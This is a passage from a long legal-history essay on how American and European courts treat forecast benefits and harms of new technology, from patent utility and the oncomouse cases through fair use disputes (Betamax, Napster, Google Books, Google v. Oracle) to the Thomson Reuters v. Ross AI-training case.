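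The judges thought the Patent Office had confused the rules for getting a patent with the rules for selling a medicine. They said a drug becomes useful in the patent sense "well before it is ready to be administered to humans". They relied on an older decision, which held that someone who shows a desirable effect in a standard laboratory animal has already made a useful contribution, even if the compound turns out to be worthless for patients. They also reasoned that if inventors had to complete Phase II trials, which test a drug on a larger group of people, the cost would keep many companies from getting patents and remove an incentive to look for cures.

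This is close to Harlan's argument, although the treatise chapter *Federal Circuit Examples* points out that the opinion did not discuss the "substantial utility" standard from *Brenner*. It also comes close to giving credit for a chance, which the judge in the invented water case did not do. Braña had to show a promising result of a kind that specialists take seriously, not that his compounds would probably cure anyone. The judges treated that result as the present benefit.

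None of Braña's claimed compounds appears to have become an approved medicine. The earlier compound that did well in mice, now called amonafide, reached a late-stage trial in leukaemia patients and failed in 2011. The Patent Office was right to doubt that success in mice would carry over to people, but the court's rule did not allow it to refuse a patent for that reason.

### "Specific and substantial"

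Gene research raised the problem again in the 1990s, when machines began to read fragments of genes far faster than anyone could work out what the genes did. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had once held that any reasonable use with a public benefit could count as "specific". In 2001, partly because of the gene fragments, it issued guidelines under which a use does not qualify if scientists must do further research to identify or confirm it.

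The test case was the Federal Circuit's *In re Dane K. Fisher and Raghunath V. Lalgudi* (2005). The seed company Monsanto owned the application, which claimed five short DNA sequences from maize leaves, each a fragment of a gene that was active when the plants flowered. Fisher did not know what the genes did, but he listed seven uses for the fragments, including mapping the maize genome, measuring gene activity and spotting genetic differences between plants.

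The court rejected all seven by two votes to one, in an opinion that contains the clearest statement of the American test. An invention must have a *substantial* use, meaning "a significant and presently available benefit to the public", and a *specific* use, meaning a well-defined and particular benefit. Fisher's fragments had no substantial use because they could only help scientists study genes of unknown function, and he had not shown that anyone had used them to find a genetic difference. They had no specific use because any of the more than 32,000 fragments in the application could be used in the same ways.

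Fisher compared his fragments to a microscope, another research tool, which anybody would agree is useful. The majority replied that a microscope immediately reveals an object's structure, whereas one of these fragments could only detect genetic material that matched itself. Judge Randall Rader, who had also sat on the *Brana* panel, disagreed. He wrote that doctors can pick out cancer cells under a microscope but still don't fully know why cancers spread, and that the microscope is useful because it brings them one step closer. He thought the Patent Office couldn't know which small step would lead to a breakthrough. Rader accepted that examiners needed a way to refuse trivial claims, but he thought they should use the separate rule against patenting obvious inventions, which earlier decisions had made almost impossible to apply to genes.

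Rader's objection is a strong account of how science works. The majority's answer concerns what the patent would have blocked, though the judges did not put it that way. Eli Lilly, Genentech and the National Academy of Sciences all supported the government, and the Federal Circuit heard warnings that several companies could end up owning patents on pieces of the same gene, leaving researchers to negotiate with all of them. The majority declined to consider this, saying that policy concerns were for Congress. Yet in *Brana* the same court had relied on the effect a strict rule would have on cancer research. An international team published the maize genome in 2009, so researchers evidently managed without patents on these five fragments, though patents might have sped up their work.

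For example, the test would apply to a chemist who isolated a new substance from a mushroom and applied for a patent on it.

- If the application states only that the substance has "biological activity", it fails, because that use is not specific.
- If it states that the substance sticks to a brain protein whose function nobody knows, and that scientists could use it to study the protein, it probably fails too. The use is more particular, but any benefit depends on what the scientists find.
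- If it reports that the substance lowered blood pressure in rats, it passes, unless the examiner can give a specialist reason to doubt the result.

The rat claim passes even if only one in 20 substances with such results ever becomes a medicine. The failed claim on the brain protein would be far more valuable if the protein turned out to cause dementia, so a planner who multiplied chances by benefits might prefer it. The patent examiner instead looks at how far the work has already gone.

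### Harmful inventions in American law

American judges once considered harm as well. In *Lowell v. Lewis* (1817), a dispute about a pump, Justice Joseph Story told the jury that an invention was useful if it was not frivolous or injurious to society. His examples of injurious inventions included new ways to poison people and to carry out private assassinations. Courts later used this idea, which lawyers call moral utility, to refuse patents on gambling machines. Manson argued from the same idea that any harmless invention must be useful, but the US Supreme Court answered that many harmless things have no use.

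The Federal Circuit almost entirely abandoned moral utility in *Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang* (1999). Juicy Whip had patented a drinks dispenser with a transparent bowl that seemed to hold the drink on sale, but the machine mixed each serving from syrup and water as it poured. A trial judge held the patent invalid because the machine deceived customers. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that other agencies police deceptive products and that Congress can exclude a type of invention from patenting, as it has done for inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

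The Supreme Court had taken a similar approach to a much larger fear in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980). Ananda Chakrabarty, an engineer at General Electric, had modified a bacterium to break down crude oil up to 100 times faster than natural strains, according to Amusing Planet's *OncoMouse* (2020). The Patent Office refused to patent a living thing, but the justices ruled against it by five votes to four. In a passage quoted by Law Wire (2006), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that patents extend to "anything under the sun" that people make. He also wrote that it made no legal difference whether the thing was alive.

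Opponents had warned the justices that engineered organisms might spread disease and pollution and reduce genetic diversity. Burger replied that the Court was not competent either to dismiss these warnings as "fantasies generated by fear of the unknown" or to act on them, and that the matter was for Congress. He also said that research would continue regardless, and that the Court's decision could only speed it up or slow it down. The bacterium was never used on an oil spill, so it produced neither the promised benefit nor the feared harm. The ruling had a much larger effect on the young biotechnology industry, which could now patent its organisms.

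### The cancer mouse in Europe

The European Patent Office (EPO), which grants patents for its member states and has its own boards of appeal, cannot leave harm to the legislature so easily. Article 53(a) of its founding treaty forbids patents on inventions whose use would be contrary to morality or "ordre public", a term that covers public safety and the environment. The best-known case under this rule concerned a mouse. Harvard researchers had inserted a cancer-promoting gene into mouse embryos, so that the mice and their descendants easily developed tumours. In 1988 the mouse became the first mammal patented in the United States (Dubois and McCallie, 2003).

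In 1985, Harvard applied for a European patent on all non-human mammals with an added cancer-promoting gene. The European Patent Office's examiners refused in 1989. They interpreted the European Patent Convention as barring patents on animals, and they thought patent law was the wrong tool for moral problems. A board of appeal sent the case back in *Onco-mouse/HARVARD* (T 19/90, 1990). It held that the convention excluded only certain categories of animal, and that the examiners had to consider morality because the gene would necessarily make animals suffer and escaped animals might do irreversible damage. It said the decision should depend mainly on "a careful weighing up" of suffering and environmental risk against the invention's usefulness to mankind.

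In *Grant of European patent No. 0 169 672 (Onco-mouse/Harvard)* (1992), the European Patent Office's examiners weighed the benefit to cancer research against animal suffering and the risk that the mice would escape. They considered any contribution to new treatments valuable because cancer is a leading cause of death. Harvard had told them that researchers would need fewer of its mice than of ordinary ones, which would reduce suffering overall, and scientists regarded animal tests as indispensable in cancer research. Qualified staff would keep the mice in laboratories, so they could escape only through misuse or gross ignorance, and the examiners held that the mere possibility of this could not be a major factor. They granted the patent but stressed that another animal might lead to a different result.

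The same year, the European Patent Office (EPO) refused to patent a mouse from the drug company Upjohn. An inserted gene made the mouse lose its hair, and the company wanted to use it for testing baldness treatments and wool production. According to *Bioethics and Patent Law*, an article from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the EPO concluded that the mouse's suffering outweighed the benefit. The outcomes of Upjohn's and Harvard's research were both uncertain. The EPO reached different decisions because it valued one goal more than the other, and neither decision depended on an estimate of the chance of success.

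Animal welfare groups, churches, Green politicians, the German state of Hesse and others then filed seventeen oppositions to Harvard's patent. The European Patent Office's *Decision of the opposition division dated 7 November 2001* (2003) records their arguments that the benefit was modest at best, that researchers had alternatives, and that the mice on the market had failed commercially. The office narrowed the patent to rodents, and six of the opponents appealed.

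By 2004, the European Patent Office (EPO) had adopted a more specific rule, which bars patents on genetic changes that are likely to cause animals suffering "without any substantial medical benefit" to people or animals. In *Transgenic animals/HARVARD* (T 315/03, 2004), an EPO appeal board held that the benefit, like the suffering, need only be likely, although the rule could be read to require a proven benefit. The board also required the suffering and the benefit to concern the same animals, because otherwise an inventor could use the benefit from modifying one species to justify harming another.

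The claim to all rodents failed at this point. Squirrels, beavers and porcupines with the gene would certainly suffer, and Harvard had no evidence that cancer research would gain anything from them. The board allowed the claim to mice because it thought a likely benefit followed from the patent's own purpose, and it had evidence that scientists had since used such mice to test tumour imaging, a combination therapy and a vaccine. It judged the likelihood of benefit as of the original filing date in 1984 and admitted later evidence only for what it showed about that date, which protects both sides from hindsight.

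The board then applied the broader weighing test from 1990 and reached the same result. It said the degree of suffering could count in principle, but called measuring it in the mice distasteful and "effectively impossible". The opponents had offered no evidence that cell cultures would work as well, and only a whole animal has an immune system. A 1996 survey of 16,000 Europeans had found 47.8% against developing such a mouse for research and 41.2% in favour, but the board objected that the question combined two issues. It compared the risk of the mice escaping to that of zoo animals escaping, and said the lack of evidence was "only to be expected of a danger yet to materialise".

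That remark shows a weakness in the test. The board inferred a future benefit from the patent's purpose, but gave a future danger almost no weight without evidence, which could not yet exist. The unequal treatment probably made no difference here, because the board had other reasons to think an escape would do little damage, but it could decide a case about a more dangerous organism. The weighing test is still in use, and the European Patent Office's *Assessment of an objection according to Article 53(a) EPC* restates it. According to NLO's *Rabbit skin extract* (2021), examiners have relied on the same exclusion to refuse a patent on a medicine made from rabbit skin, and the applicant appealed.

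### Whether patent rulings show how courts treat risk

Harvard's victory came 19 years after its application and about a year before the patent was due to expire. Its representative told the board that the invention had been "remarkably unprofitable". Canada's Supreme Court had refused a patent on the mouse in 2002 because it did not consider a higher life form a "manufacture" or "composition of matter" under Canadian law. These rulings did not decide whether scientists could breed the mice. As the European Patent Office explained in 1992, a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but gives the owner no right to use it. Harvard still had to obey the laws on animal testing, and Upjohn's defeat did not affect its freedom to breed hairless mice.

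This makes patent rulings poor evidence of how a judge would treat a dangerous technology. The EPO's examiners could say that danger alone was no reason to refuse a patent because specialised authorities would control how people handled the invention. A judge deciding whether to stop a company from releasing an engineered organism may have no such authority to rely on. Refusing a patent can even work against safety. The board in T 315/03 noted that a patent might reduce the number of modified mice for a time, since only the owner and its licensees could make them.

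Patents influence which technologies companies pay to develop, as the judges in *Brana* recognised, so refusing a patent could slow a harmful invention by making it less profitable. But this effect is indirect. A judge who leaves an invention's dangers to Congress, as Burger did, has not found that those dangers are small.

Patent cases are better evidence of how judges treat predicted benefits, because the applicant must offer one and somebody must decide whether the proof is enough. They also show judges taking seriously the harm that a patent does by keeping other researchers out. Fortas relied on that fear in 1966 without evidence, but some emerged later in the dispute over Harvard's cancer-prone mouse. DuPont, which held the rights to the mouse, set licence terms that many scientists resented, and did not ease them for publicly funded researchers until it reached an agreement with the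 US National Institutes of Health in 2000. The utility requirement could not have prevented the dispute, since a mouse that reliably gets cancer has an obvious use.

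## Fair use from the video recorder to Google v. Oracle

Patent applicants lose if they cannot show that their invention is useful now. Copyright law leaves more room for future benefits, because the developer of a new technology is usually defending itself against a claim of copying and not asking for a right of its own. A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy a work, but American law excuses some copying as *fair use*. Judges developed this exception in the nineteenth century, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976, which lists four factors for courts to consider:

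1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education,
2. the nature of the copyrighted work,
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how substantial that part was,
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The statute gives the factors no weights and mentions neither new technology nor public benefit. Lawyers defending a new technology therefore raise its benefits in two ways. They argue that the copying serves a different purpose from the original, for example because it lets people search books and not just read them, or they argue under the market-effect factor that the owner loses little and the public gains a lot. Copyright owners also rely on forecasts, since a "potential" market includes sales that nobody has made yet.

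### The Betamax forecasts

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony for damages and an injunction against making and selling the Betamax, one of the first home video recorders. Sony had not copied any programmes itself, so the studios had to show that viewers were infringing copyright and that Sony was responsible. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the studios by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

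Each side had surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978. Both surveys found that most owners used the machine mainly for what the justices called time-shifting, which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. Many owners also kept libraries of tapes, however. In Sony's survey, 81.9% of owners watched at least as much ordinary television as before, and 83.2% said the machine had not changed how often they went to the cinema.

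The studios predicted that ratings would miss people who taped a programme, that audiences for live television, reruns and cinemas would shrink, and that viewers would skip the advertisements. The trial judge rejected each prediction. Nielsen, the ratings company, could already detect when a recorder was running. A larger first audience raised the price of reruns. Owners recorded 92% of programmes with the advertisements included, and only 25% of owners fast-forwarded through them. The studios' experts admitted that time-shifting alone would do "not a great deal of harm", and the studios admitted they had lost nothing so far. The judge called the harm "speculative and, at best, minimal".

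Writing for the majority, Justice John Paul Stevens put the burden of proof on the studios because home taping was not commercial. If it had been, judges could have presumed the harm. Instead, the studios had to show "some meaningful likelihood" of future harm by a preponderance of the evidence. Unlike the company in the invented water case, they only had to prove a meaningful chance of the harm they predicted, so a well-supported one-in-five chance of heavy losses might have been enough. Stevens used the public benefit of wider access to free broadcasts to justify making the studios prove harm, but he never had to weigh that benefit against a proven loss.

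Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, would have made Sony bear the risk of uncertainty. He thought proving even probable harm might be impossible while a technology was new, so the studios needed to show only a "reasonable possibility" of harm. He limited this rule to copying that adds nothing for the public beyond what the first author provided. A scholar who quotes a book produces new knowledge, he wrote, while a viewer who tapes a film merely watches it. His standard was worded much like the majority's "meaningful likelihood" of harm, but the trial judge had declined to predict the effects of home taping because the studios' forecast rested on so many assumptions, and Blackmun would have counted that uncertainty against Sony.

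Blackmun also found a market that the trial judge had overlooked. He reasoned that people who paid for recorders and tapes would probably have paid the studios a royalty too, so every free recording cost the studios a possible sale. But this reasoning would condemn nearly all unpaid copying, since an owner can always say that the copier should have bought a licence. Lower courts later counted only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and lawyers now argue over that limit in lawsuits about AI training.

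Stevens also borrowed a rule from patent law, holding that selling copying equipment does not make the seller responsible for customers' infringement if the equipment is "merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Time-shifting was one such use because it was fair. Some copyright owners also testified that they did not mind it, including officials from the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues and Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day.

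Events soon disproved the gloomier forecasts. In 1982 Jack Valenti, the studios' chief lobbyist, had told Congress that the video recorder was to American film producers what the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home. By the late 1980s Americans were spending more on buying and renting videos than on cinema tickets, and in 2004 they spent more than twice as much on videos as on tickets. Blackmun had mentioned video rentals only as a business that home taping would damage.

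This history does not prove that the boom depended on Sony's victory. The money came from prerecorded tapes and discs, which people could have played on machines that carried a royalty. The appeals court had suggested a royalty as an alternative to an injunction. The studios' prediction that viewers would skip advertisements also came true. The trial judge had thought that skipping them would be too tedious for most viewers, but digital recorders made it easy about 20 years later.

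### Lawful uses that had not arrived yet

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy music from each other's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers kept the index that let people find them. As many as 87% of the files on offer may have been copyrighted. Record companies obtained a preliminary injunction in July 2000, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the reasoning behind it in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001).

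Napster said its users were sampling music before buying it, or getting digital copies of CDs they already owned. It also pointed to musicians who allowed free copying, and in a 2000 brief it called this authorised sharing "substantial and growing". The judges were not persuaded that sampling was fair, because users kept the whole song permanently, whereas the record companies' own samples lasted 30 to 60 seconds or expired. They distinguished users who already owned the CD from Betamax owners because a song listed on Napster became available to millions of strangers. The record companies had not asked the court to stop the authorised sharing.

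The record companies also had evidence of lost sales, which the studios had lacked. One expert surveyed college students about their music buying, and another found that album sales had fallen in college markets. A third argued that free copies made it harder for the record companies to start selling downloads. Napster's expert concluded that file sharing generated more CD sales than it displaced, but the trial judge, Marilyn Patel, chose not to rely on his survey because she found that he had barely supervised it. She also had doubts about the sales study, and the student survey covered only one group of users, but she considered both good enough for a preliminary ruling.

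The appeals judges added that even if CD sales rose, this would not entitle Napster to take over the new market for paid downloads, in which the record companies had begun to invest. The court thus gave weight to harm in a market that barely existed. It also gave some weight to Napster's future. Patel had considered only how people were using the service, and the Ninth Circuit said she should also have considered what it was capable of. This did not save Napster, because the industry had told it about more than 12,000 infringing files and it had not removed them all, although it could have blocked them. The video-recorder rule gives much less protection to a company that runs a service and knows what particular customers are doing with it than to one that sells a machine and has no further contact with the buyer.

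Napster shut down its file-sharing service in July 2001. Revenue from recorded music in the United States roughly halved between 1999 and the mid-2010s, before subscription streaming revived it. The decline fits the record companies' forecast better than Napster's, though economists have disputed how much of it file sharing caused.

Grokster and StreamCast tried to avoid Napster's mistake by giving away software that worked without a central index, so that they could not see who was copying what. Two lower courts ruled for them because people could also use the software lawfully. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005; text at FindLaw). Justice David Souter held that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the product has. The evidence of that aim was unusually strong. StreamCast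 had planned advertisements calling its software the "#1 alternative to Napster", neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising when people copied more. StreamCast's chief technology officer had written that the goal was to get sued because it was the best way to get into the news.

Under Souter's approach, the Court did not have to decide how much lawful use is enough. Six justices discussed the question anyway and split evenly. The figures before them from Sony and Grokster were similar. About 9% of Betamax recordings had been of programmes whose owners testified that they did not object, and about 10% of the files on Grokster's network appeared to be lawful.

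Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Anthony Kennedy, thought Grokster had not provided enough evidence of lawful use. Its evidence was mostly statements from supporters, some of them second-hand. Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, had said in a declaration that the Archive welcomed people sharing its old films through the software, but when lawyers questioned him he knew of nobody who had done so. Ginsburg wanted evidence of a "reasonable prospect" that substantial lawful uses would develop over time. She also criticised the lower courts for confusing this software with peer-to-peer technology (direct exchange between users' computers) in general.

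In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Stevens and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the same evidence was sufficient. He wrote that 10% lawful use might not be enough if that share were fixed, but that it was enough if lawful use could reasonably be expected to grow. He read the word "capable" to require a plausible future use, not just a theoretical one. He expected peer-to-peer software to carry research data, free software, licensed music and broadcasters' archives. He also worried about the burden of requiring more proof. An inventor who needed business plans and profit estimates to defend a product might face a long trial, and one who guessed wrong could owe at least $750 for each infringed work, or $750,000 for 1,000 songs.

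Both justices turned out to be partly right. Grokster closed in November 2005 after a settlement, so nobody found out whether its lawful uses would have grown. Other companies did put the technology to some of the uses that Breyer expected. Spotify, for example, used peer-to-peer connections to help deliver licensed music until 2014. Ginsburg and Breyer disagreed about what the forecast should cover. Grokster's prospects were poor, which matters a lot if a court looks only at the defendant's product but much less if the aim is to protect a whole type of technology. Breyer said that Grokster's own wishes were irrelevant. His approach protects inventors better, but it also lets a company whose customers mostly infringe defend itself by pointing to lawful products that somebody else may build.

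### Copying for a different purpose

While the file-sharing cases were in progress, judges were paying more attention to the purpose of copying. In a 1990 article, Judge Pierre Leval proposed the idea of *transformative use*, which is copying that serves a different purpose from the original work. The Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a dispute over a rap parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and ruled that a commercial parody can be fair use. The Court also treated fair use as a defence, so the person who copied has to prove it. This moved the burden closer to where Blackmun had wanted it, though for different reasons.

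Leval wrote the opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Google. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, many of them still in copyright, without asking the authors. People could search the full text, but for books in copyright they saw only "snippets", each about an eighth of a page. Leval found Google's purpose highly transformative because the search engine gave people information *about* books, such as which ones mentioned a subject, rather than the books themselves.

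The authors argued that snippets would replace sales, but their researchers had tried for weeks to reassemble books from snippets and never recovered more than 16% of any book's text. Leval accepted that Google would cost authors some sales, for instance when a reader needed only a single fact, but he required a "meaningful or significant" effect on the market and found none. The authors also feared that hackers would steal the scans and release them. Leval took this seriously as a theory of harm, but Google had shown that it kept the scans on computers separate from the public internet, and the authors offered no evidence that this was inadequate. No leak had happened, and Google won because it could describe its precautions, not merely because the danger was unproved.

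Courts came closer to weighing a benefit against a loss in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java SE, a software platform Oracle later acquired, to build Android, its phone operating system. The lines let programmers call ready-made functions with commands they already knew, according to Stanford's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* A jury found that the copying was fair use, an appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with Google by six votes to two. The justices did not decide whether copyright covers such code, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*.

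Breyer wrote for the majority that courts should consider not only how much money the owner might lose, but also the source of the loss and the benefits that the copying is likely to bring the public. He relied on what the jury could have found, including that Java SE's owners were badly placed to succeed in smartphones whether or not Google copied the code. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2021) notes that he thought Google's copying might even have helped Oracle by keeping Java popular among programmers. Millions of programmers had already learned the commands, and Breyer feared that if Oracle could control the use of those commands, it could hold back new programs that others might write.

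Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, read the evidence of harm very differently. He pointed out that Amazon had paid for a licence to use Java in its Kindle, then used Android's existence to negotiate a 97.5% discount. This evidence was much more specific than anything the studios had offered against the Betamax. Breyer answered that the jury had heard conflicting evidence and could have blamed Oracle's losses on something else. The result therefore depended partly on who had decided the facts. If the first jury had found for Oracle, the same evidence might have supported its verdict. The benefit was also easier to establish than in most disputes over technology, because by 2021 Android already ran on billions of devices. TVNewsCheck reported that Breyer's remarks on public benefit could make Hollywood nervous, since lawyers would probably quote them in disputes unrelated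 to code.

Two years later, the Supreme Court narrowed transformative use in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016 the foundation that owns his copyrights licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,250, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that a new meaning is not enough. A court must look at the particular use in dispute. Here the foundation had licensed a picture of Prince to illustrate a magazine article about him, and Goldsmith licensed her photographs for the same purpose. If the original and the copy serve the same or very similar purposes and the copying is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other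 justification.

This ruling concerned only the purpose factor, and it left *Google v. Oracle* standing. But developers will find it harder to defend a technology by saying that its output is new or creative. They must also explain why they needed to copy the particular work and show that the result does not serve the same purpose as the original. Justice Elena Kagan predicted in dissent that the decision would stifle creativity, which will be as difficult to check as Harlan's prediction about chemists.

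The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, lost a year later. It scanned printed books and lent the scans online, normally to no more readers at once than the number of physical copies it and its partner libraries held. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed libraries, it dropped that limit for several weeks. Four publishers sued over 127 books, though the Archive hosted more than 3.2 million copyrighted ones, according to Insurance Journal (2024). In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit ruled for the publishers without relying on the 2020 suspension of the limit. It held that lending whole books to readers in this way was not transformative.

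The Archive offered expert studies that found no measurable loss of sales, and the publishers offered no sales data of their own. The publishers still won, because the judges required the Archive to disprove market harm, found gaps in its studies and inferred that a free digital book would replace a paid one. The judges considered the lending non-commercial, so under the rule that Stevens applied to home taping, the publishers would have had to show a likelihood of harm.

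The Archive also argued that its lending helped readers and researchers. The court replied that this benefit came at the expense of authors and, in the long run, readers. MediaPost's *Internet Archive's E-Book Lending Infringes Copyright, Appeals Court Says* quotes Judge Beth Robinson as writing that a ruling for the Archive would permit copying that "diminishes the incentive to produce new works". This was also a forecast, and no one had tested it against what authors did during the programme's 13 years. The Archive did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to *Hachette Book Group, et al., v. Internet Archive*, a page by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

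### Does fair use favour new technology?

Developers won three of these six technology disputes and lost three. The table leaves out *Warhol*, which was not about a new technology.

| Case | Winner | Existing users | Did it replace the original? | Proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony (1984) | Developer | Millions of owners, mostly time-shifting | Whole programmes, but viewers could already watch them free | None, and the studios admitted no losses |
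| Napster (2001) | Copyright owners | Tens of millions, mostly infringing | Yes, whole songs | A survey and sales data, both disputed |
| Grokster (2005) | Copyright owners | More than 100 million downloads of the software, mostly infringing use | Yes, whole songs and films | Huge scale of copying, disputed effect on sales |
| Google Books (2015) | Developer | Anyone searching for books | No, only snippets | Some lost sales, none shown to be significant |
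| Google v. Oracle (2021) | Developer | Billions of devices and millions of programmers | Disputed | Lost licence fees, with a disputed cause |
| Internet Archive (2024) | Copyright owners | Readers of millions of scanned books | Yes, whole books | Inferred, without sales data from the publishers |

Napster and Grokster lost even though they were among the most popular software of their time. Their popularity counted against them because it showed the scale of the infringement. Having many users helped the winning defendants only when a judge had another reason to consider what those users were doing lawful.

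The winners and losers differ much more clearly in whether their products substituted for the original works. Napster, Grokster and the Internet Archive all gave people complete works that they might otherwise have paid for, while Google Books helped people find works. The Betamax also copied whole works, but its owners had already been invited to watch them for free. *Google v. Oracle* fits this pattern least well, because Google won even though Thomas, in dissent, had good evidence that Android took customers from Java.

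Proof of harm mattered mainly when it was unclear whether the new use would substitute for the original. The studios lost in 1984 partly because they had no evidence of harm, but 40 years later the publishers won without sales figures because the judges thought it obvious that a free book competes with a paid copy of the same book. The change in the burden of proof also helped the publishers, and a developer today cannot safely rely on the *Sony* majority's requirement that the copyright owner show a likelihood of harm.

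Fair use therefore favours technologies that do something with a work other than deliver it to its usual audience, rather than new technology in general. It gives little weight to the size of the benefit, even when it is enormous, as with free access to most recorded music or to millions of books. Six famous cases cannot show how often developers win, especially because three of them were partly about a company's responsibility for what its customers did.

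These cases suggest that it helps a defendant to keep operating during a lawsuit. Google was first sued over scanning books in 2005, and that dispute ended in 2016. Oracle sued Google in 2010, and that case ended in 2021. No court stopped either product in the meantime, so by the end Google could point to services that people were using. Napster faced an injunction about a year after it opened, when most of the lawful uses it promised were still predictions.

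## Fair use and the training of AI models

Developers train an AI model by adjusting the numbers inside it until it performs well on a large set of examples. For a language model, the examples include books, articles and web pages, many of them under copyright, which the developer has to copy first. When copyright owners sue, developers usually plead fair use, and they often add that AI will do so much good that copyright should not slow it down. In the leading American rulings, judges have given this argument less weight than developers hoped, mainly because they consider what the public gains from the copying, which can be much less than what it gains from the technology.

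### A search engine trained on Westlaw

Ross Intelligence sold a search engine for lawyers. A user typed a legal question in ordinary language, and the software returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy. The software needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

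Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase Solutions. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Many of the questions came from Westlaw's *headnotes*, its editors' short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Markus Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026). Unlike Google, Ross had no users to point to when a judge considered its benefits.

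In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, first thought that the dispute needed a jury. In 2023 he reasoned that Ross might have created a new kind of research platform, and he wanted jurors to decide whether protecting "a creator or a copier" would better serve the public. He reread the material before the trial scheduled for August 2024, then postponed it and asked for new arguments. In February 2025 he reversed himself, admitting at the start of his opinion that wisdom does not always come to him and that this time it had come late (Bibas 2025).

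Bibas now ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes without a trial, which a judge may do if no reasonable jury could disagree. Much of the evidence came from Ross's own expert, who reported that the memo questions matching a batch of 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed from the underlying court opinions. Bibas compared the texts one by one and included only the headnotes where he considered the copying obvious. He left the other disputed headnotes, and whether some copyrights had expired, for trial. He also decided that the headnotes were original enough to be copyrighted, comparing an editor who picks out a point of law to a sculptor who chooses which marble to cut away.

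Ross and Thomson Reuters each won two of the four fair use factors. Ross won on the nature of the work, because headnotes are not very creative, and on the amount copied, because its users never saw a headnote. Thomson Reuters won on purpose and market effect, which matter more. Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival research tool. Ross cited earlier cases that allowed copying as an intermediate step towards a new product, but Bibas replied that those cases concerned computer code, which the developers had to copy to make programs work together.

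Bibas resolved uncertainty about the market against Ross. He counted both the market for legal research and a potential market for data to train legal AI, and he did not think it mattered whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools on the headnotes. Ross had the burden of proof and had not shown that "these markets do not exist and would not be affected". This is close to what Blackmun wanted in the Betamax case. Bibas wrote that the remaining issues did not involve "factual prediction", but assessing a potential market requires prediction, and Ross lost on this point because it had not disproved the market or the harm to it.

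He dealt with the benefit to the public in one paragraph. People have an interest in reading the law, he wrote, but court opinions are already free, and nobody has a right to Thomson Reuters' analysis of them. Copyright encourages companies to build good research tools by letting them earn money from those tools. In *Google v. Oracle*, the copied commands were valuable because programmers were used to them, but Ross could have written its own summaries or paid LegalEase to write them.

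Suppose that Ross's search engine was worth $10 million a year to lawyers, and that the same engine trained on freshly written questions would have been worth $9 million. The copying would then have contributed only $1 million of the $10 million annual benefit.

### The appeal and national security

Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, and made larger claims there. In its September 2025 brief, Ross argued that its use of the headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). In March 2026 it sent the judges a letter about a legal dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross called a finding of fair use "paramount"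 to national security because the government "heavily relies on AI models" and the models need training data. Ross also warned that losing would stall AI development. It later cited a Justice Department statement on AI. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters said the statement did not support fair use.

A search engine that had been closed for five years could not contribute to national defence, so this argument depended entirely on how the ruling would affect other companies. It assumed that a decision about legal headnotes would also bind developers of general-purpose models, that those developers could not buy or replace the material, and that the military would end up with worse AI as a result. Each assumption might be true, but all of them had to be, as with the chain of events that the Supreme Court rejected in *Clapper*.

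On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Writing for the three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) said Ross made the case appear "to concern the future of AI legal technology" when it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges asked whether Westlaw's headnotes were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair, and their answer did not depend on how much good AI might do.

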